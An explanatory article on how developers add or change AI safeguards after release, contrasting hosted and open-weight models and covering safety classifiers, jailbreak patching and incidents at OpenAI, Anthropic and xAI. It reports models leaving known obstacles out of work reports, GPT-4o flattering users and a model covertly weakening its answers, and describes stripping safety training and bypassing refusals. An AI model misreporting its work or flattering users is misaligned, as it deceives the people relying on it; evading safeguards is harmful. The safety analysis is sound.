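# Adding safeguards to AI models after release

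## What can a developer still change once a model is released?

An AI safeguard is any measure meant to prevent, detect or limit harm from a model. Examples include training a chatbot to decline certain requests, a program that scans its answers, a hidden mark in the images it makes, and a rule for closing the accounts of people who abuse it. Developers put many safeguards in place before release and add others later, after users, journalists or outside testers find a problem. Adding or changing a safeguard after release is a retrofit.

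How much a developer can do to add safeguards after release depends mainly on who holds the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. A hosted model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, runs on servers that its developer or a cloud partner controls, so the developer can change almost everything about it at any time. People reach it through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and alter. Examples are Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The developer of such a model can publish a better version, but people have to choose to switch to it.

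"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so nobody outside the company could rebuild the model from scratch. This matters less for safeguards than it might seem, because the weights are enough to repurpose a model.

### From weights to an answer

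A language model is a file of numbers called weights, often billions of them, plus a fairly short program that combines them with a piece of text. Developers change the model's behaviour by changing the weights, because the file contains no written rules, such as "do not explain how to make nerve gas", that they could edit. They usually do this through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. In refusal training, the examples show the model declining certain requests. Kim (2026), in *The Open-Weight Problem*, describes the result as a thin layer of behaviour, with the model learning not to use some of the knowledge that remains in its weights.

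Whoever runs a released model can change how it picks each token (a word or piece of a word) without any training, because the settings for this step lie outside the weights. The model computes a score for every token that could come next. The program running it turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Drawing the token is called sampling. Usually, a token with score z gets a probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T, the temperature, is set by the operator. If there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 0, the first has an 88% chance of being drawn at T = 1 and a 98% chance at T = 0.5. Refusal training changes the scores, raising those of openings like "I can't help with that" after certain requests. An operator can instead change the temperature or the rule for drawing tokens, and some watermarks (hidden statistical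 patterns that a detector can find) work at this step.

A typical product also has a system prompt, filters, and logs around the model. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator puts before every conversation. Filters, often safety classifiers, are separate models that read requests or answers and flag or block some of them. Logs record who asked what. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a guide from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), groups safeguards in a similar way, into those in the model itself, those in the software around it, and procedures such as checking who the customers are.

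### One request, two routes

Suppose someone asks a hosted chatbot for a program that steals passwords. The request reaches the developer's servers with an account attached, and the server adds the system prompt before it. The developer can rewrite that prompt in minutes for new conversations. Businesses that build on the API usually write their own system prompts, so a fix to the developer's own app may not reach their users. A classifier may then block the request before the model sees it. The developer can sometimes make a classifier stricter just by lowering the score at which it blocks requests, but training a new one takes longer.

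If the request gets through, the model uses its weights to generate an answer. The weights are the slowest part to change, because the developer has to fine-tune the model, test that nothing else has broken and then replace the model on its servers. Going back to an earlier version is quicker, since that file already exists. After the model generates an answer, another filter can check it before the user sees it. The developer also keeps a log and may close the user's account based on what it contains.

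Users cannot undo these safeguards, but they can evade them with a jailbreak, a prompt written for that purpose. Although this is a real weakness, the attempts pass through the developer's servers, where staff can study them and fix the vulnerability.

When the same request goes to a downloaded copy, every step that ran on the developer's servers runs on the user's own machine instead. The user can delete any default system prompt, and the user's software does the sampling. If the developer supplied a filter with the model, it works only while the user keeps it running. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such tools valuable to release but trivial to disable. Any logs are stored on the user's disk.

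That leaves the refusals in the weights, which do travel with the file but are cheap to remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment by Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of the version of Llama 2-Chat with 70 billion parameters (individual weights) for under $200 of computing. Most people would not need to do this themselves, because others have already posted versions with the safety training removed for anyone to download. Users can also weaken a model's safety behaviour by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which this happened when well-meaning users fine-tuned a model for something harmless.

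The original refusals still help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, and for those users the refusals keep working. But the safeguards in a downloaded copy stay as they were at release. If the developer later trains a more careful version, only people who choose to download it will get it, and someone who wanted the password stealer has no reason to do so.

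A developer has more control over a hosted model after release than over an open-weight one, as Casper and colleagues' comparison of two OpenAI models shows. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then restored the previous version after outside evaluation found the update excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same for downloaded copies of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A developer can stop offering the file, which AISI's guide considers worthwhile because it slows the spread, but existing copies keep working. A licence does not make up for this lack of control very well either. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's models served Chinese military purposes even though Meta's licence prohibited it.

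| | Hosted model | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| **Refusals** | The developer can change the system prompt or a filter quickly, and the weights more slowly. Users can try to get round the change but cannot remove it. | The developer can publish a stricter version. Old copies stay as they were, and users can train the refusals away. |
| **Marking** | The developer can add a mark during sampling or to the finished file. Users cannot switch it off, though they may be able to damage the mark afterwards. | A mark that depends on accompanying software disappears when the user changes the software. Only marking trained into the weights travels with them, and users can retrain those too. |
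| **Monitoring** | The developer can start logging and reviewing new requests at any time, and can close accounts. | The developer sees nothing that happens on a private machine. |
| **Withdrawal** | The developer can switch the model off for everyone. | The developer can stop new downloads from its own page. Existing copies keep running and circulating. |

Developers have less control over open-weight models after release, but users can rely on the models staying the same. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists it as a benefit that providers cannot change or retire these models. A hospital or laboratory that needs the same behaviour next year may want an open-weight model for this reason, even though it also makes the model hard to fix.

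### Cases in between

Many arrangements fit neither column neatly. One is the snapshot, a fixed, dated version of a hosted model that customers can keep using. A company that has tested its product with one snapshot will often pin it, which means setting its software to request that version by name even when newer ones are available. Refusals trained into the next version do not reach that company's users until the company switches. But the old snapshot still runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can apply a new filter to it immediately and can force the switch by retiring it.

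Some developers also sell access through cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which run the weights in their own data centres. The developer's control then depends on its contract with the cloud company. The developer may have to hand over a new version and wait for the cloud company to install it, and the cloud company may run the filters and keep the logs. Withdrawing the model is still practical, because the developer has to deal with only a few known firms that have signed agreements.

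Fine-tuning through an API lets customers influence a model's weights without receiving the file. The customer uploads examples, and the developer trains a private variant on them and keeps it on its own servers. This can defeat refusal training in much the same way as fine-tuning downloaded weights. *MAIAM* cites work by Zhan and colleagues, who removed a closed model's protections through its fine-tuning API. But the developer can inspect the examples before training, filter the variant's answers and delete the variant afterwards. Because each variant is trained from one particular version of the model, a later repair to the main weights does not reach it unless someone repeats the fine-tuning on the repaired version.

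If a model's weights leak, the developer can no longer add safeguards to the leaked copies, just as with an open-weight model. In February 2023, Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, but within about two weeks the weights were circulating on file-sharing networks. After a leak, a developer can still improve its own hosted service, but those changes don't reach the leaked copies, which also lack the filters and logs that surrounded the original.

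The last case is probably the most common way to use the biggest open-weight models. Running one takes far more hardware than most people own, so they send requests to a company that hosts it. That company can filter, log and ban like any other host, and Kim says cloud-hosted models may be an exception to the rule that nobody can monitor open weights. A developer that hosts its own model has the full set of controls, but only over that service. A customer who dislikes a new filter can use the same weights through a different host, or download them.

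### How far behind, and how widely spread

Open-weight models are only months behind the best hosted ones, so the inability to undo their release is already a problem. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available proprietary model first matched an open-weight model's score on an index that combines many benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November, and the figure grows daily until a better open-weight model appears. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer.

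Other estimates of the gap differ somewhat. Between January and May 2026, the research group Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months on its own index. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at roughly 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Public scores may therefore overstate how capable open-weight models are. The gap also varies by subject. According to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of a report by Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models, two open-weight models solved 69% of the tasks in one software engineering test, while the leader solved 74%. On a test of scientific work, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 13% and OpenAI's hosted GPT-6 Astra scored 63%.

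In cybersecurity, AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as hosted models that were 4 to 7 months older. For most of 2025, its tests had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months. Epoch AI's Barry later estimated the lag at 6 to 7 months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Its testing suggests that V4-Pro's safeguards would hardly slow anyone down, since the model refused tasks only occasionally and testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

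A developer attempting to recall a model would want to know how many separate parties hold it, but nobody knows that number. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face and found 2.04 billion cumulative downloads by March 2026, six times the figure a year earlier. This counts every request for a file, so automated systems that fetch the same model repeatedly inflate the total. The total can also understate use, because a company can download a model once and serve it to many people.

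Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese news article on Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, reports that models above 100 billion parameters make up only 1% of all downloads to date among Hugging Face models of known size. The most capable open-weight models tend to be very large, so they probably sit on relatively few machines, many of them belonging to hosts.

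Many people who download a model also alter it. A derivative model is made by fine-tuning, merging or compressing another model's weights. In its summer report, quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen alone, with 180 to 210 new ones a day. By the end of November the count had passed 170,000. (Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 in August, according to Fortune's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026).) Most derivatives are presumably harmless adaptations to a language, a task or a smaller computer. But Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models exist specifically to disable safeguards, and that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

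Derivatives also keep old weights in use. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts, Meta's share of open-model traffic fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later, according to Lambert and Brand's data. Those data cover only the ten most used models each month. But in February 2026, about 11% of new derivatives were built on one of Meta's Llama models. A corrected Llama would not fix any of those derivatives until its maker repeated the work on the new weights.

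## How are a hosted model's refusals changed after launch?

The developer of a hosted model has four main ways to make it refuse more or fewer requests after launch. From fastest to slowest, the developer can edit the system prompt, add or retrain a safety classifier, send flagged requests to a weaker model, or fine-tune the model and release a new snapshot. Only fine-tuning changes the weights. The other three leave the model just as capable of giving a dangerous answer, so they work only on the requests they catch.

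### Editing the system prompt

A developer can write an edit to the system prompt and put it in place in minutes, although a careful one will spend longer testing it. Such an edit suits problems where the model can behave well but doesn't by default. OpenAI had such a problem in November 2026 with its new models GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays from the company's safety report that both were more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. For instance, a model might not mention that a file it needed was missing. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, instructions that the company added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

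The Codex instructions changed how the models report their work rather than what they refuse, but a developer can add refusals the same way. The tendency to leave obstacles out of their reports is still in the weights, so businesses that write their own system prompts would presumably need similar instructions.

Added instructions work less well against people trying to get round them. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) compared five quick fixes for newly discovered jailbreaks. In one, a language model wrote a short defensive text to attach to every user's prompt, revising it until known attacks failed and similar harmless requests still worked. The text reduced successful attacks, but retraining a classifier reduced them more and blocked fewer harmless requests.

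### Building a classifier from written rules

A developer can train and replace a safety classifier without touching the main model. The classifier can block a whole subject, such as chemical weapons, even if the main model would answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds them. Staff first write a "constitution", which lists permitted and restricted kinds of content. The restricted list for chemical weapons includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry. A classifier trained without the permitted list would block too much.

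Next, a language model without refusal training writes requests and answers that fit each category. Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers add a pool of harmless requests, then fine-tune a language model to tell harmful examples from harmless ones. They can cover a new danger by editing the rules and repeating the process.

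Anthropic's original system had one classifier for requests and another for answers. After every token, the second estimated how likely the full answer was to be harmful, and cut the answer off if the estimate passed a threshold. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000, and they spent more than 3,000 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions at even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One apparent success came from an error in the surrounding software, which let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

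The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be suitable for everyday use. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version that blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Anthropic's newer system uses much less compute. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that some harmful exchanges looked innocent when the classifiers read the request and the answer separately. They replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. This was more robust but used 50% more compute, so they added a lightweight first check and ran the exchange classifier only on suspicious exchanges.

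In the final version, the first check is a linear probe. While a model generates text, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm. This takes almost no extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier made from a small Claude model also examines the exchange, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. A probe depends on the activations of one model, so a developer will probably need to retrain it for each new set of model weights.

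| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious bypasses per million test queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Exchange classifiers in two stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is clear, but the evidence for better protection is weaker. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final version over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious bypass, which is too few to be confident that it protects better than the two-stage system. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on all eight target questions. The fairer comparison for the 0.05% refusal rate is with the 0.073% from Cunningham and colleagues' rebuilt version of the older system, though they also compare it with the 0.38%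 from 2025.

### Why most blocks are mistakes

If harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even a very accurate classifier blocks will be harmless. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier blocks 95% of the harmful ones and 0.1% of the rest. It blocks 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 0.9% of its blocks are correct.

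Halving the rate of false positives would still leave about 5,000 wrong blocks, and fewer than 2% of blocks would be correct. Because so few blocked requests would be harmful, a developer can't treat a block as proof that the user meant harm, or learn much about the harmful requests that get through by counting blocks.

Lowering the threshold would catch more harmful requests but also block more harmless ones. To reduce both kinds of error, the developer needs a classifier that better distinguishes the two, which usually requires retraining.

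### Retraining after a new attack

Peng and colleagues showed that a classifier can learn to block a new attack from very few examples. They started with one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak, had a language model write 1,000 attempts at similar attacks for each kind, and fine-tuned a classifier on these and on harmless requests. This reduced the success rate of the same kinds of attack by an average of 99.6%, and that of variants the classifier had not seen by 93.6%.

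Those tests used models that are now old, and they assumed the developer could spot a successful attack afterwards. Quick patching works well if attackers need many attempts to do damage, but it is much less reassuring if one detailed answer is enough, because the first attacker may have it before the patch.

The Chinese security company Sangfor sells businesses a classifier that now does this on live traffic (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*). When a new threat gets through, staff confirm it and supply about 30 examples. Language models then write around 4,000 harmful and harmless examples, and the system keeps all those that the current classifier labels wrongly or with low confidence, plus some easier ones. It trains a fresh classifier on these and on the material from earlier threats. Because each update starts fresh, Sangfor can discard a bad one without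 affecting the next.

Before the new version goes live, its F1 score, which reflects both missed threats and false positives, must be at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and drop by no more than 5 points on any older one. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about 2 hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did it by hand. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, and Sangfor's staff took over.

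A fully automatic system may not detect that it needs an update. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a classifier that detects unusual prompts and learns from them, reaching its best performance on a new attack after a median of two training steps. But when Ming and colleagues tested it on two kinds of misinformation written in ordinary language, it flagged none of the prompts as unusual and never adapted. Sangfor's system has its own check for unfamiliar subjects, but many gaps are discovered through customer reports. One example is a bank noticing requests for help with gambling that the classifier had let through.

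### Sending flagged requests to a weaker model

A developer can send a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. This is called a fallback. The weaker model is usually already running as a product, so adding a fallback takes about as long as building the classifier that triggers it. If the classifier already exists too, the developer can make the change in days.

False positives matter less with a fallback, because someone with a harmless question still gets an answer, though a worse one. The developer can therefore flag more requests. But the method works only if the weaker model cannot give much dangerous help, and harmful requests that the classifier misses still go to the stronger model, whose weights are unchanged.

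### Training a new snapshot

Of these methods, only fine-tuning changes what the model itself tends to refuse. It doesn't depend on a classifier noticing each request, so it can fix a problem that appears in too many forms for a filter to recognise. However, it leaves most of the underlying knowledge in the weights and doesn't reach customers who have pinned an older snapshot.

It is hard to measure how long it takes to change a model's refusals, because developers usually release these changes together with other improvements. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Fable 5.1 twelve weeks later, on 1 September, but the newer model was also better at coding and science. After an incident involving Hugging Face, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse harmful cybersecurity requests more reliably, but that model was also more capable.

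A developer can also train a model in a way that makes its refusals faster to change later. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company could make the model stricter, and have it refuse a wider range of requests, for users flagged as potentially high risk. OpenAI can make this change without training the model again.

New training can undo old protections, so OpenAI retests its models on jailbreaks that worked in the past. With GPT-6.2, it found that resistance to jailbreaks had worsened and adjusted the models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. Mowshowitz calls this only a partial fix.

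### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic combined these methods over several months with Fable 5. It launched the model with classifiers that blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that, in the company's tests, the model could have given someone developing a biological weapon abilities they could not find elsewhere. The company expected many false positives, but it estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would delay the release by weeks or months. Flagged requests went to a weaker Claude model. Anthropic also gave a small group of trusted organisations Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.

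The launch documents also disclosed a safeguard that users would not be able to see. If someone asked for help building frontier language models, such as designing the hardware or training infrastructure, Fable 5 would keep answering but be less effective, instead of falling back to another model. Willison (2026) quotes this passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. It comes from the 319-page system card, the safety report that Anthropic published with the model.

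According to the system card, Anthropic could do this by changing the prompt, attaching a small set of extra trained weights, or using a steering vector, which is a set of numbers added to the model's activations to push its answers in a particular direction. Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Its stated reason was that recent models could speed up their own development, and that the restriction would avoid helping the developers most willing to break its terms of service.

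Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's own goals. Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the AI research group Fast.ai, argued in a post quoted by Fortune that the lab with the best model should stop using it for frontier AI work and give everyone else access. A practical objection is that someone who sees a block can rephrase the request, complain or use another model, but someone who gets a quietly worse answer may spend days looking for a mistake in their own code. They are also unlikely to report a false positive, so the developer has less information for improving the classifier. The argument for secrecy is that a visible block helps people evade it by showing them when an attempt has failed.

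Anthropic gave up the secrecy a day after launch. Flagged requests of this kind would visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason. The company told Fortune that it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

Two days later, Anthropic was dealing with a technique that Amazon researchers had found for making Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), by 30 June the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of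 cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

This may have been a large sacrifice for a small gain in safety. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit code. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4, based on how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work on, how little effort they need and how easy they are to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0, whatever its other features. The bypass that led to the suspension would presumably rate at or near 0.

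In August, Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards. It spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users could get answers about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology much more often, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Claude Opus 5. Before the update, users reported that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped partway through a task, according to The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'*.

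Fable 5.1 brought similar changes in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* tells users of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than with the previous safeguards. Part of the reduction came from a change in Anthropic's rules, which now let people use the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits for them. The classifiers still block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. Anthropic chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1 because it is better at cybersecurity, and its classifiers remain more likely to intervene than those on Opus 5.

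### Did fewer false positives let more harm through?

The public evidence does not settle this. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier in the August biology update "would still generally trigger" for harmful content and for research that could be used for good or harm. It does not report how often the old and new classifiers missed harmful requests.

Readers can't tell from the 85% drop whether the classifier misses more harmful requests. Suppose the service in the earlier example cuts its 10,000 false positives by 85%, to 1,500. If the classifier still catches 95 of the 100 harmful requests, total blocks fall by 84.2%, from 10,095 to 1,595. If it now catches only 80, total blocks fall by 84.3%, to 1,580, even though four times as many harmful requests get through (20 instead of 5).

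In August, Anthropic described the 85% as the reduction in all biology-related fallbacks, but in the Fable 5.1 announcement it described the figure as the reduction in fallbacks on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Both could be true if nearly all the original fallbacks came from such requests.

There is somewhat more evidence for the cybersecurity changes. Anthropic commissioned tests of Fable 5.1's safeguards from two outside organisations, along with automated testing by the security company Gray Swan, and reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak. This is reassuring about the worst failures, but "critical" is the top level of Anthropic's scale, so the result doesn't rule out less serious bypasses. Searching for jailbreaks also doesn't measure how many plainly worded harmful requests get through.

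A better test would be to run the old and new classifiers on the same harmful and harmless requests and publish both error rates. Ming and colleagues did this for Sangfor's classifier. On gambling-related requests, the original version caught 43% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 18% of the harmless ones. After retraining, it caught 99% and wrongly flagged 1.5%. A developer can therefore reduce both kinds of error at once, although these figures cover only a threat that Sangfor had already identified.

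## Why do some fixes to hosted models fail?

A developer can change a hosted model within hours and still not solve the problem. The change may stop only one form of the bad behaviour, cover only one of the places where people use the model, or create a new fault. Developers can also release a fault without noticing because they never measured that behaviour. OpenAI and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, ran into all of these problems between 2025 and 2026.

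### GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025

OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o was a fairly successful repair, but the fault came from an attempt to improve the model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update in ChatGPT on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. VentureBeat (2025) noted widespread reports that it supported delusions.

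The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. In reinforcement learning, reward signals score the answers a model writes, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Suppose, for example, that the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 90% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, with 0.77 to the flattering answer's 0.54. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, with 0.70 to 0.65.

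OpenAI's automated test results looked good before the launch, but none of the tests specifically tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. This was weak evidence, because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of feedback that had probably pushed the model towards flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

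By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. Free users got the old version back before paying users, according to a post by chief executive Sam Altman in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

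OpenAI's rollback depended on still having the older weights and on that version behaving better. If every earlier version has the same fault, a developer can't fix it by rolling back.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release. It also promised to let problems such as deception or unreliability block a launch, even if users liked the new model. Until then, it had used its deception tests more to track progress than to stop releases.

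### Grok's old instructions, July 2025

In May 2025, Grok denied the Holocaust and repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and published the prompt, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). The company also said it would stop employees from changing the prompt without approval and would monitor Grok constantly.

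These measures did not prevent another failure two months later. On 7 July, xAI updated code behind the Grok account that replies to users' posts on X. xAI said the update accidentally restored a set of old instructions, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Grok began echoing extremist views from the posts it was answering, and praised Adolf Hitler.

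On 8 July, xAI said it was deleting the posts and had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). xAI also suspended Grok's public replies about 16 hours after the update. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reported that people could still talk to Grok privately. xAI then removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt.

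Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, thought a real repair would probably require retraining. In Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, Ringer calls filters and prompt changes "Band-Aids". But Ringer assumed that Grok's antisemitic posts came from an early release of a new model, Grok 4. If xAI's explanation is right, the immediate cause was Grok's instructions rather than its weights, and removing those instructions should have been enough to stop these particular posts. Elon Musk, xAI's founder, also said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which deleting old instructions would not necessarily fix.

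In May, xAI had tried to control who could edit Grok's system prompt. The bad instructions in July came in through an update to other code, so tighter control of the prompt would probably not have stopped them. xAI needed to test the complete system, with all its instructions, before each update went live. Antisemitic replies were an obvious thing to test for, given what Grok had written in May. xAI also had the earlier example of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Twitter users got to praise Hitler less than 24 hours after its release in 2016.

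### Grok's image restrictions, January 2026

xAI reacted more slowly when people used Grok to undress others in photographs. The European non-profit AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. It found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", Computer Weekly reports. Most were women, and about 2% appeared to be minors.

*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that in early January, Grok's account posted that "we" had found "lapses in safeguards" and were urgently fixing them. But according to *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced*, X's safety team announced no change to Grok on 3 January and instead warned that it would treat anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content like someone who had uploaded it.

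NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Grok Nudify Controversy* (2026) reports that the first restriction came on 9 January, when Grok began telling people who called on it in public posts that only paying subscribers could use its image tools. The Verge found that free users could still undress people through the Grok tab on X, the Grok app and the Grok website. xAI had restricted the most visible route but not the website and app, which, according to Kotaku, produced far more graphic material than the public account. Subscribers could still make the same images through public posts.

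On 14 January, X announced further restrictions in a statement quoted in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026). It said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. It also blocked all users from generating such images through the account or the Grok tab on X, but only in places where they were illegal. As X described them, both measures applied to Grok on X, not to the separate app and website. Ofcom (2026), the UK's communications regulator, called the changes "a welcome development" but continued the investigation it had opened two days earlier.

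Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok with clothed photographs of themselves and one another. Grok's public account had improved, but between 14 and 16 January the chatbot produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had told it that the person pictured was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the images to degrade the person.

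On 27 and 28 January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts, or 67%, down from 82% earlier. With so few prompts, the drop could be chance, and xAI did not say whether it had changed anything. The reporters didn't test how well Grok blocked requests for full nudity or explicit sex acts. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama all refused the same or nearly the same prompts, so it is hard to blame Grok's failures on the limits of current technology.

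Other tests found more gaps. A reporter for The Verge uploaded photographs of himself, and Grok removed his clothes from them in its app, on its website and in the chat on X. The website did not require an account, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026). AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations on 19 January and found that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity, Euronews (2026) reported. This shows that people could still make such images, but not what share of attempts succeeded.

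In June, Wired still found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to getting round the restrictions were also circulating openly. Blocking new images doesn't remove those already online, so a developer that also hosts the images has to find and delete them separately.

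In July, the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). By 14 October, Ofcom had not decided whether X had broken the law, and its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), says it is still gathering evidence. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January and had not reached a decision by early December.

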